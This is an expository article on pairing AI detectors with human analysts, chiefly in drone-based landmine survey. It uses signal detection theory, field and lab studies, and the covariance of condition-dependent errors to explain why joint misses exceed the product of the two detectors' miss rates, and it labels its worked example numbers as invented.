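# Combining an Imperfect AI Detector with a Human Evaluator: How Condition-Dependent Errors Affect Reliability

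## The detection task and its terms

In human–AI detection, a trained person and a machine-learning system examine the same material for the same danger, such as a cancer in a mammogram, a weapon in an X-rayed suitcase or a mine in a field. Each misses some targets and reports some that are not there. Organisations pair them hoping that one will catch what the other misses, which happens less often when both tend to fail on the same material. Undergrowth or a blurred image can raise both error rates at once, while fatigue from a long shift affects only the person.

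Mine survey in Ukraine is an example of the detection task. A team flies a drone in overlapping passes over ground that may hold mines, and software stitches the photographs into one large mosaic. At Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation, staff used to go through each mosaic frame by frame and mark every suspected mine by hand. Since December 2023, according to Kyaw Lin Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, an AI has marked the suspicious points first, and a person then labels each one confirmed, suspect or removed. By October 2025 the organisation had run over a million images through SpotlightAI, one of the two services it uses, and more than 17,600 of the points the system detected were labelled confirmed.

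Missed mines and wrongly marked points can both have serious consequences. If neither the images nor the survey's other evidence, such as interviews with residents, reveals a mine that is present, the team records no hazardous area and recommends removing the site from the national database. A wrongly marked point can enlarge the area that a clearance team has to work through, and clearing one such area can take months or years.

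### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

A *target* is the thing to find, here a mine. A *case* is one item to judge. For drone images, the convenient case is a tile, one small square of the mosaic, because an analyst can count the tiles that hold no mine. The analyst needs that count to calculate how often empty tiles are wrongly marked as mines, and a survey that counts only marked points does not provide it.

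A detector, human or machine, either flags a case or passes it as clear. A *miss* is a case with a target that the detector passes as clear, and the miss rate is the share of cases with a target that it misses. A *false alarm* is a case without a target that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a target that it flags. Medicine mostly uses the complements of these rates. *Sensitivity* is one minus the miss rate, or the share of cases with a target that the detector flags. *Specificity* is one minus the false-alarm rate, or the share of cases without a target that the detector passes as clear. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that contain a target.

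A single "accuracy" figure does not distinguish between these quantities. According to The Star's *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026), the HALO Trust, the world's largest mine-action organisation, has reached around 70 percent accuracy with AI on drone images of contaminated land. If that is the share of mines that the AI finds, it misses about three in ten. If it is the share of marked points that turn out to be mines, the figure does not show how many mines the AI misses. If it is the share of all tiles that the AI classifies correctly, it is a poor score, because where one tile in a hundred holds a mine, a program that never flags anything is right on 99 percent of them.

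Gasser (2024), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, gives a figure that is easier to interpret. A drone with sensors and AI could at the time detect a few types of mine, visible on the surface, over 95 percent of the time. This figure is a sensitivity, and it applies only to easy targets. It comes without a false-alarm rate, which a reader needs to judge the detector, because a program that flagged every tile would find all the mines. Gasser wants mine action to reject AI for finding individual mines until extensive research has shown it to be reliable.

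Measuring either error rate requires knowing where the targets are. The Norwegian People's Aid report compares a survey team that had the AI with one that did not, and finds the first 2.85 times as "accurate". Accuracy here means the share of the land each team covered that was confirmed as hazardous, which was 4.88 percent with the AI and 1.71 percent without it. But the teams worked in different villages, and nobody knew how many mines each village held. A team that happened to get more heavily mined villages would score higher regardless of its skill. Kyaw Lin Htut does not claim that the AI caused the difference, and the result does not include a miss rate.

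In the United Nations Development Programme's field trial of May 2024, the organisers knew where the targets were because they had laid them. *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems for Humanitarian Mine Action in Ukraine* (Crowther and Shepel, 2024) describes how they placed 27 real munitions, free of explosive, in a test area of 1.44 hectares and recorded the position of each and whether it lay in the open, under vegetation or in the soil. One team, using only optical cameras, found 78 percent of the surface objects in this area, a miss rate of 22 percent. Both kinds of error were still hard to measure. The organisers could lay the items only the day before testing began, so fresh soil probably gave away some of the buried ones and made detection rates look better than they would in an old minefield. Heavy contamination of the test range also interfered with the calculation of false-alarm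 rates.

Prevalence matters when someone has to act on a flag, because it affects how likely the flag is to be right. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes when a disease becomes rarer or more common, but notes that the make-up of a study population can shift them indirectly. As targets become rarer, a smaller share of flags is right, because cases without a target increasingly outnumber cases with one, and even a low false-alarm rate then produces many false alarms.

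### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard account of why a detector makes both kinds of error and why reducing one tends to increase the other. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists adopted it to study perception. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, introduces it with a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps and has to decide whether anyone is there. The same reasoning applies to a tile.

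Suppose that a detector reduces each tile to one number, a score for the strength of the evidence that it contains a mine. An AI produces this score explicitly. For a person, the score is an assumption of the model, and the brain need not hold it in any one place. Scores for tiles without mines form a bell curve around a low average, varying because some tiles contain round stones, tins or odd shadows. Scores for tiles with mines form a second bell curve around a higher average, varying because some mines lie in the open and others under leaves. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same spread.

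The curves overlap, so some empty tiles score higher than some tiles with mines. The detector flags every tile whose score is above a cut-off, called the *threshold* (for a human, also called the criterion). The miss rate is the part of the mine curve below the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the no-mine curve above it.

A lower threshold catches more of the faint mines but also flags more of the stones and tins, and a higher one does the reverse. Moving the threshold therefore cannot reduce both kinds of error at once; that requires the curves to be farther apart. The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures this separation as the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Despite its name, it is a different quantity from sensitivity, which changes with the threshold.

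An experimenter never sees the curves, but can recover both d′ and the threshold from two observed rates:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = z(specificity)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The threshold is measured as a distance above the average of the no-target curve. In Landy's worked example, an observer judges 60 trials with a signal and 60 without, and answers "yes" on 47 of the signal trials and 21 of the no-signal trials. Sensitivity is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35, so d′ = 0.784 − (−0.385) = 1.17, and the threshold is 0.385. These formulas assume that the two curves have equal spreads. If scores vary more for tiles with mines than for tiles without, a single d′ no longer describes the detector at every threshold.

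The theory also gives a best place for the threshold, once somebody has put a price on each error. With prevalence p, it is

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

The first term is the midpoint between the curves. The threshold rises from there when targets are rare and falls when misses do serious harm. Landy points out that these effects conflict for baggage screeners and radiologists, whose targets are very rare but can be disastrous to miss. In experiments, people usually shift their threshold in the right direction when targets become rarer or the payoffs change, but by less than the formula requires.

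### The running example

A *condition* is a circumstance that changes error rates, such as vegetation in mine detection. *Comparing Surface Landmine Object Detection Models on a New Drone Flyby Dataset* (2024) tested four detection models on drone footage of surface mines and found that all four generally performed well from heights of 2.5 to 5 metres over light vegetation. The researchers tried thermal images for heavy vegetation, but the results were inconclusive.

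The example used throughout the following sections reduces this to two conditions, clear and obscured. **All its numbers are invented.** The AI and the analyst each judge every tile.

| Invented example | Share of cases | AI miss rate | Human miss rate | AI false-alarm rate | Human false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Obscured | 30% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
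| Average | 100% | 0.155 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The shares in the second column make up the *condition profile*. They are the same for mined and unmined tiles, so in this example obscured ground is no more likely to be mined than clear ground. Each average weights the two conditions by their shares. For example, the AI's average miss rate is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.155.

On average, the AI misses fewer mines than the analyst but raises more false alarms. In terms of signal detection theory, the AI's d′ in clear conditions is z(0.95) − z(0.10), or about 2.93, and the analyst's is z(0.90) − z(0.05), which is the same number. They therefore tell mines from stones equally well in clear conditions and differ only in their thresholds, which are 1.28 for the AI and 1.64 for the analyst. Raising the AI's threshold to 1.64 would give it the analyst's error rates in those conditions.

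On obscured ground, d′ falls to about 1.1 for the AI and 1.0 for the analyst, and no threshold makes up for the loss. To bring the AI's miss rate on obscured tiles down to 0.05, its rate on clear tiles, an engineer would have to lower the threshold until the AI flagged about 71 percent of the obscured tiles that hold no mine.

The table leaves prevalence and costs open because neither changes the rates in it, but both affect how useful those rates are. Suppose 100 tiles in 10,000 hold a mine. At its average rates, the AI flags about 85 of the mined tiles and 1,287 empty ones, so roughly one flag in sixteen is correct. With the same prevalence, a d′ of 2.93 and equal costs for the two errors, the formula for the best threshold gives 3.03. A detector using that threshold would raise almost no false alarms but miss 54 percent of the mines. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the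 two terms in the bracket cancel, the threshold drops back to the midpoint, and both error rates are about 7 percent. Under this model, then, much of a detector's apparent quality depends on the cost someone has assigned to a missed mine.

So far the table describes two detectors working alone. Organisations put them together in three main ways:

- The AI and the human judge every case separately, and a fixed rule turns their two answers into one.
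- The human judges every case with the AI's output in view.
- The human judges only the cases that the AI flags.

The Norwegian People's Aid workflow is the third arrangement if the reviewer checks only the points the AI marked, and the second if the reviewer also searches the rest of the mosaic. The difference matters for mines the AI misses, because in the third arrangement no person looks for them.

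The invented table fits the first arrangement, in which each detector keeps its own error rates. The AI misses 15.5 percent of the mines and the analyst misses 22 percent. If only one of them misses a mine, the other may still detect it, but a mine that both miss stays in the ground unmarked, so it matters how often both miss the same mine.

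## How conditions change the accuracy of the AI and the human

How often the AI and the analyst miss the same mine depends partly on how each one's error rate changes with conditions. The invented example shows these changes in a table with one row per condition, and field results often come in the same form. In the Ukrainian trial that Crowther and Shepel describe, the team with only optical cameras found 62 percent of the plastic objects and 57 percent of the metal ones in the main test area. A team that added a magnetometer found 71 percent of the metal objects and 67 percent of the buried ones.

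A table assumes nothing about how errors grow as conditions worsen, but it needs many cases. Every further condition multiplies the rows and leaves fewer targets in each. When a condition is a measured quantity, such as the percentage of ground that plants cover, an analyst can fit a curve through all the data instead. The usual choice is the logistic curve, an S-shape that stays between 0 and 1:

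miss rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × cover))

The miss rate on bare ground depends on a, and b sets how fast it rises with cover. In the invented example, suppose plants cover 10 percent of each clear tile and 60 percent of each obscured one. The curve through the AI's two miss rates, 0.05 and 0.40, then has a = −3.45 and b = 0.051 per percentage point of cover. At 35 percent cover, it gives a miss rate of 0.16.

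Because the curve bends, a field's average cover can give the wrong miss rate. If half the tiles have 10 percent cover and half have 60 percent, the average cover is 35 percent. The curve gives a miss rate of 16 percent at that cover, but the AI misses 22.5 percent of the field's mines. The safe procedure is to calculate the miss rate for each tile and then average the results.

### Separating discrimination from willingness to flag

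Both the table and the logistic curve describe one error rate at a time. Signal detection theory describes misses and false alarms together, by giving each condition its own d′ and its own threshold:

miss rate = Φ(threshold − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(threshold)

Here Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x, so it reverses the function z from the previous section.

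In the invented example, moving from clear to obscured ground lowers the AI's d′ from 2.93 to 1.09 and its threshold from 1.28 to 0.84. If only d′ had fallen, the AI would miss 57 percent of the mines on obscured ground and still raise false alarms on 10 percent of empty tiles. The lower threshold reduces misses to 40 percent but doubles false alarms to 20 percent. The threshold can fall even if nobody changes the AI's settings, because the theory measures it from the average score of empty tiles. If leaves and shadows raise those scores, a fixed cut-off sits closer to their average.

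Separating discrimination from the threshold matters because the same rise in misses can have two causes with different remedies. Suppose the analyst's miss rate on clear tiles rises from 10 to 27 percent. This could happen because the threshold rose from 1.64 to 2.33 while discrimination stayed the same, or because d′ fell from 2.93 to 2.24 while the threshold stayed the same. In the first case, false alarms drop from 5 to 1 percent, and the analyst can recover the missed mines by flagging more readily. In the second case, false alarms stay at 5 percent, and recovering the mines without extra false alarms requires a better image. An organisation therefore needs to record false alarms as well as misses to tell the two causes apart.

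### Vegetation cover

For mines on the surface, the most detailed measurements of how a condition affects an AI's errors are for vegetation. In *Modeling the Effect of Vegetation Coverage on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles-Based Object Detection*, Baur, Dewey and colleagues (2024) tested YOLOv8, from the widely used "You Only Look Once" family of object-detection models, on the small PFM-1 "butterfly" mine. They simulated grass growing over a mine in images and measured how the model's *recall* (the machine-learning term for sensitivity) fell as the grass hid more of the mine. A sigmoid, the S-shape of the logistic curve, fit the decline well.

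To apply the curve to real ground, they built a height map of each site from overlapping drone photographs and used it to estimate how tall and dense the plants were. They counted only the cover from plants at least 4 centimetres tall, because shorter plants can't completely hide an object 4 centimetres high. They then used the curve to predict recall at each spot and mapped the results. They also counted how much of the ordnance at each site the detector actually found.

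| Surface | Cover from plants of 4 cm or more | Predicted recall | Ordnance found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarpaulin | 0.6% | 99% | 71 of 75 (95%) |
| Dirt | 1.4% | 99% | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Gravel | 1.6% | 99% | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| Salt flats | 3.8% | 99% | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Farm field | 4.2% | 98% | 60 of 72 (83%) |
| Grass and dirt, first site | 5.6% | 98% | 77 of 100 (77%) |
| Grass and dirt, second site | 7.8% | 97% | 83 of 99 (84%) |
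| Flower field | 20.0% | 81% | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| High vegetation | 19.6% | 78% | 55 of 100 (55%) |

The two sites with the lowest predicted recall did have the lowest recall, but the prediction was too high at every site. On gravel, where almost nothing grows, the detector missed a fifth of the ordnance, so something other than plants must be responsible. Stones are an obvious possible cause. In high vegetation, the prediction was 23 percentage points too high. The vegetation curve is therefore more useful for estimating how much plants reduce recall than for predicting total recall.

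The counts are also too small for fine comparisons between sites. With 25 of 30 objects found on the salt flats, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 66 to 93 percent, which includes the rates in half of the other rows.

Conditions also vary a great deal within one site. In high vegetation, the predicted recall averages 78 percent with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so the detector should find nearly everything in some patches and very little in others. The condition profile matters just as much between surveys. At the measured rates, the same software would find 83 percent of the ordnance in a survey of 70 percent dirt and 30 percent high vegetation, but 67 percent if those shares were reversed.

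### Temperature, time of day and flying height

A thermal camera shows a mine that is warmer or cooler than the soil around it. Mines and soil heat up and cool down at different speeds, so this contrast changes through the day and disappears at *thermal crossover*, when both reach the same temperature. A visible-light camera depends on lighting and shadow instead. Surveyors might therefore hope that each kind of image would show mines the other misses.

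Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025) tested this in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, with 21 inert mines on the ground in Kansas. They flew in January and May, after sunrise, at noon and before sunset, and blended the red-green-blue and long-wave infrared images in steps of 10 percent. *AMLID* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2025), which describes the dataset, reports average ground temperatures from −10.9 °C after sunrise in January to 34.4 °C before sunset in May.

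Their main measure is *mean average precision*, which averages precision, the share of flags that are right, over the whole range of thresholds, so it mostly reflects discrimination. Averaged over mine types, the YOLO models scored 51.1 percent on visible light alone, 51.2 percent with a tenth of thermal image mixed in, and 14.5 percent on thermal images alone. Thermal imaging added almost nothing. But the thermal camera recorded 336 by 256 pixels, against 1,920 by 1,080 for the visible-light camera, so the test compares two cameras as much as two parts of the spectrum. Baur's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, made a broader comparison of 34 datasets and 143 pieces of ordnance and also found that visible-light drone images were the most accurate method for surface targets.

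Average recall fell from 76.6 percent at 5 metres to 41.3 percent at 20 metres, but the effect of height depended on the season. At noon, the models scored about 95 percent at 5 metres in both May and January. At 20 metres, the May noon score fell to 45.5 percent, while the January noon score stayed above 85 percent at every height. A logistic model therefore needs a term for the combination of height and temperature, because a curve in either one alone would miss this pattern. Gallagher and colleagues suspect that thermal crossover caused the drop in May, though the plants were also dormant and the soil frozen in January, so temperature was not the only difference between the two months.

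The evidence on time of day is contradictory. Across the 27 YOLO models, January afternoon gave the highest average score of the six periods. But in a comparison of YOLOv11 with three other kinds of detector, all four did badly on January afternoon, and YOLOv11 scored less than half of what it did in the morning. The models in the two comparisons were trained differently, and the test set has only five distinct photographs for each combination of period and height, or twenty per period, all from one site. That is too few to recommend a time of day for survey flights.

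### Sites unlike the training data

An AI learns what mines look like from a particular set of images, so its accuracy on other images from the same collection can be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of nine families of detector on images of imitation mines in Italy, then tested them on other Italian images and on images from the United States. Every version did worse on the American images, but the size of the drop varied widely. The medium-sized YOLOv8 found 83 percent of the mines in Italy and 32 percent in the United States. For the large version of RF-DETR, a detector with a different architecture, the share found fell from 81 to 68 percent.

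These detectors kept the threshold that had worked best on Italian validation images, so they may have missed more mines in the United States only because that threshold was too high there. But YOLOv8's precision fell along with its recall, dropping from 91 to 71 percent. Per 100 mines, it made about 8 wrong flags in Italy and 13 in the United States. If the threshold had been the only problem, wrong flags would have decreased, so YOLOv8 probably got worse at telling mines from background, unless the American images contain more empty ground per mine. Mean average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold, also fell, from 89 to 49 percent.

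A second study, led by Sharifa Karwandyar, Thomas Pingel and Alex Nikulin at Binghamton University, found a different pattern when detecting PFM-1 mines from drones. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that their model found 93 percent of the mines in ordinary testing but 24 percent in images from a separate collection, while precision rose from 57 to 74 percent. Per 100 mines, correct flags fell from 93 to 24 and wrong ones from about 70 to 8. A large increase in the effective threshold would produce this result, and lowering the cut-off might then recover some of the missed mines. Calculating how many would require the false-alarm rate. Precision can't replace it because precision also changes with the density of mines in the images.

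A new site changes several conditions at once. The American images in the first study differ from the Italian ones in background, slope, camera angle, distance and the look of the mines, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. Incorrect labels can also account for part of an apparent failure. In the original release of the dataset, the labels of the two mine types were swapped in the American images. Correcting them raised the average score of the YOLOv8 models on those images by about 25 percentage points.

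The problem also occurs outside mine detection. Rock-Torcivia cites a study of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81 percent of which lost accuracy on data from outside the original source. For an organisation that buys a detector, recall measured on the developer's own images is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the recall it will get.

### Rare targets

A blurred or distant image gives a person less evidence, as it does an AI, and lowers the person's d′. But human error rates also depend on factors outside the image. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) lists three difficulties in searching baggage besides limited visibility: screeners do not know which forbidden item to expect, a bag may hold several, and most bags hold none.

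*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, is the classic demonstration that rarity by itself causes misses. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered displays that resembled X-rayed bags. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

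In Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 follow-up experiments, false alarms fell as misses rose. This suggests that mainly the threshold increased, while discrimination stayed much the same. If d′ stayed constant, a rise in misses from 7 to 30 percent means the threshold increased by about 0.95 standard deviations.

The best threshold, given by the formula in the previous section, also rises as targets become rarer, so raising the threshold is not a mistake in itself. For a d′ of 2.93, going from 50 percent prevalence to 1 percent calls for a rise of 1.57 standard deviations, however serious the two errors are. The seriousness of the errors determines the level from which the threshold should start. A person who starts at a level suited to minor mistakes will miss far too many weapons or mines after raising it.

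The simple theory also leaves out the searcher's decision about when to stop looking. People tend to stop sooner when targets are rare, because almost every quick "nothing here" turns out to be right. A heavy workload has a similar effect if it leaves less time for each image. Zhou, drawing on earlier research, treats the time people take to answer "absent" as depending strongly on their rule for stopping. Changing the threshold for flagging objects does not help a searcher catch one they never looked at.

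Stopping early can look like poor discrimination. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the analyst skips a tenth of the clear tiles and judges the rest as well as before. The miss rate rises from 10 to 19 percent, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5 to 4.5 percent. The formula then gives a d′ of 2.57 instead of 2.93, although the analyst's ability to recognize mines has not changed.

### Long watches

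Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) showed that people get worse at watching for rare events as time passes, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. Observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps. About a dozen times each half-hour, the pointer made a double step, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed roughly 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and 26 to 28 percent in each later half-hour, so most of the decline came early.

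Psychologists still disagree about how much of the decrement comes from weaker discrimination and how much from a higher threshold or lapses of attention. The question is hard to settle, probably because lapses also lower the measured d′, as in the skipped-tiles calculation. If a higher threshold explained the whole decrement in Mackworth's experiment, the threshold would have risen by about 0.4 standard deviations, less than half the rise in the low-prevalence experiment.

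Neither experiment used trained screeners or mine analysts, so the miss rates should not be applied to those jobs. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. Recent experiments on human–AI teams often include neither rare targets nor long sessions. In Zhou's test, 18 students each judged 300 images in about 45 minutes, with nine seconds allowed per image, and 30 percent of the images held a forbidden item. Real checkpoints have far fewer targets and longer hours, so human miss rates are likely to be higher there than in a test of this kind.

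### Which conditions harm which detector

Thick vegetation harms both detectors. The counts by surface show this directly for the AI, but the evidence for people is less direct. GIM International's *How UAV Lidar improves landmine clearance planning* describes how the HALO Trust looked for old minefields around Cuito Cuanavale in Angola. Plants had grown over the trenches, bunkers and craters that would have marked the minefields, hiding these signs from people on the ground and from visible-light and thermal cameras on drones. This is field experience without a measured error rate, but the effect is hard to doubt because neither a person nor a program can use light that never reaches the camera. Great flying height and small mines probably harm both detectors too. Gallagher and colleagues describe anti-personnel mines as harder for both human and machine methods, but they measured only the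 machines.

An unfamiliar site is the condition most likely to harm only the AI's accuracy, or at least to harm it much more than the human's. The Binghamton model did somewhat better on 3D-printed replicas than on real inert mines, and the researchers suspect that the paint, or a Cyrillic letter cut into the real mines to mark them as training devices, explains the difference. A person who knows the mine's shape would hardly be affected by either, but this is only a plausible guess, because Lekhak and colleagues gave none of their American images to human analysts. People might also do worse at an unfamiliar site, for example on American grass after training on Italian gravel.

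Judging by how the software works, low prevalence and long watches directly harm only the human. An AI with fixed settings gives an image the same score no matter how many images it has already processed or how many of those were empty. Its miss rate within a given condition therefore stays the same when targets are rare. Zhou likewise describes automated systems as immune to fatigue. However, if engineers choose the AI's threshold using test images that are full of mines, that threshold will be wrong for ground that has few.

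Whether a condition affects the AI, the human or both can depend on how the work is organised. Blur from a badly focused drone camera makes both the AI and the analyst less accurate if the analyst reads the drone's images, but only the AI if the analyst walks the ground instead. The invented example assumes that both read the same images. Obscured ground therefore raises both miss rates on the same tiles, which makes joint misses more common than you would expect from the two average rates.

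## Joint misses when errors are independent within each condition

Multiplying the average miss rates of the AI and the analyst underestimates how often both miss the same mine, even if neither influences the other, because most of the mines each one misses are on obscured ground. In the invented example, the product is 0.155 × 0.22 = 0.0341, or about 34 mines in every 1,000, but the true figure is almost twice as high.

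Suppose that 700 of 1,000 mined tiles are clear and 300 are obscured, and that the AI misses 35 of the clear tiles and 120 of the obscured ones. If errors are conditionally independent, then within each condition the analyst is equally likely to miss a tile whether or not the AI missed it. The analyst therefore misses a tenth of the 35 and half of the 120, which gives an expected 63.5 joint misses, a rate of 0.0635. The analyst misses 41 percent of the tiles that the AI missed, but only 22 percent of all mined tiles. The rate is higher on the AI's misses because 77 percent of them are obscured, compared with 30 percent of all mined tiles.

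### The covariance formula

The calculation works for any number of conditions. Let p(c) be the share of mined tiles in condition c, m(c) the AI's miss rate there and h(c) the analyst's. Under conditional independence, the chance that both miss a mine in condition c is m(c) × h(c). The joint miss rate is the average of this product over the conditions:

joint miss rate = Σ p(c) × m(c) × h(c)

Now write M and H for the two average miss rates. The *covariance* of m and h measures whether the two rates rise and fall together. It is the average product of their distances from their own averages:

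cov(m, h) = Σ p(c) × [m(c) − M] × [h(c) − H]

Multiplying out the brackets turns the right-hand side into the joint miss rate minus M × H, so

joint miss rate = M × H + cov(m, h)

With only two conditions, the covariance is the product of the conditions' shares and the differences between conditions in the AI's and the analyst's miss rates. Here, that is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.05) × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.0294. Adding it to 0.0341 gives 0.0635, as before.

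The product of the average miss rates therefore equals the joint miss rate only when the covariance is zero, for example when one detector's miss rate is the same in every condition. If the analyst does better where the AI does worse, the covariance is negative and the product overestimates the joint miss rate. The table pairs the same AI with three analysts who all miss 22 percent of mines on average.

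| Invented example | Miss rate, clear | Miss rate, obscured | Product of averages | Covariance | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original analyst | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0341 | +0.0294 | 0.0635 |
| Steady analyst | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.0341 | 0 | 0.0341 |
| Analyst with the opposite weakness | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.0341 | −0.0147 | 0.0194 |

Replacing the original analyst with the one who has the opposite weakness would cut joint misses by more than two-thirds, even though the two analysts would score the same if each were tested alone.

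The covariance also produces an error correlation. For misses, this is

error correlation = (joint miss rate − M × H) / √[M(1 − M) × H(1 − H)]

For the original pair, the correlation is 0.0294 / 0.150, or about 0.20. It is zero within clear tiles and within obscured tiles, and appears only when the two sets of results are pooled. An organisation that finds correlated errors in its pooled records therefore can't conclude that the analyst has been copying the AI. For the analyst with the opposite weakness, the pooled correlation is about −0.10.

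False alarms follow the same formula, with false-alarm rates in place of miss rates. In the invented example, the two detectors jointly flag 1.25 percent of the empty tiles, while multiplying their average false-alarm rates gives 1.04 percent. This gap is smaller than the one for misses because the false-alarm rates differ less between clear and obscured ground.

### Programs that find the same inputs difficult

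The formula comes from research on software reliability. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs every program on each input and takes the majority answer. Designers hope that a mistake in one program will not occur in the others.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written separately can still be expected to fail together. They imagined a whole population of programmers who might write a program to the specification. For each input, they considered the proportion of this population whose programs would fail on it, which later work calls the input's *difficulty*. Two programs drawn at random from the population fail independently on any given input. But both have the same pattern of difficulty across inputs, so m and h are the same function, and the covariance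 becomes a variance:

joint failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

Because a variance can't be negative, such programs can at best fail independently on average, and they do so only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. In the mine example, if a second detector had the same miss rates as the AI and their errors were independent in each condition, the two would jointly miss 5.0 percent of the mines, not 2.4 percent.

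Joint misses can be common even when errors are independent. On a field where every tile is obscured, the AI and the original analyst jointly miss 20 percent of the mines, their worst result. Their errors are exactly independent there because the condition never varies.

A difference that is small for coins can be large for very reliable systems. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which, on about 99 percent of inputs, no program fails, and on the rest, up to a tenth of programs fail. The average program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs. An engineer who assumed independence would expect a majority vote of five programs to fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice and chose these values for illustration.

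Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that all programs share one pattern of difficulty. Teams that use different methods may struggle with different inputs, so m and h can differ and the variance becomes a covariance. If the covariance is negative, the programs will, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

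Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this formula to a radiologist and a computer tool that marks suspicious features on mammograms. It gives the rate at which the tool fails to mark a cancer and the radiologist fails to notice it, provided that the tool's marks do not change what the radiologist notices unaided. The pair can also fail when the radiologist looks at a correctly marked cancer and judges it harmless.

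### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

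Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on the same million cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested several million times.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, while their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed.

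The published counts also allow a calculation closer to the joint miss rate. An average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and an average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on about 0.4. Joint failures were therefore more than 50 times rarer than failures of a single program, which is a large benefit, but multiplying the failure rates would have predicted a factor of nearly 2,000.

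Pairs of programs differed widely, which the averages don't show. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of them. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, never on the same case as any Virginia program. This is weak evidence of useful diversity, because failures were so rare that independence would have produced only about one shared failure.

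Some of the shared faults came from the geometry in the task. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. A common teacher does not explain the shared faults, because all those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

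Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They objected that the students who wrote the programs had not followed a disciplined development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own experiments had turned up very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input, as many did in their experiment. They found no sign that the most recent of their critics' experiments had tested independence.

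Knight and Leveson's best evidence is a replication by a group that was led by David Eckhardt of NASA and included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also rejected independence. According to Knight and Leveson, the teams that wrote the programs had used a method close to the one the critics recommended. An even better method might make failures less dependent, but at the time nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment.

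The reply is less convincing when it describes the rejection of independence, for this one programming problem, as the original paper's only conclusion. Knight and Leveson had also suggested that engineers put off using N-version programming in life-critical systems until there was more evidence. One experiment with short student programs supports that advice less strongly than it supports the statistical result. The issue is topical again because language models make it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

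### Negative covariance and separate work

If the covariance is negative enough, two poor detectors can together miss nothing. Suppose the AI finds every mine on clear ground but misses 52 percent on obscured ground, while the analyst finds every mine on obscured ground but misses 31 percent on clear ground. Their average miss rates are still about 0.155 and 0.22, but there are no joint misses because one of them finds every mine in each condition.

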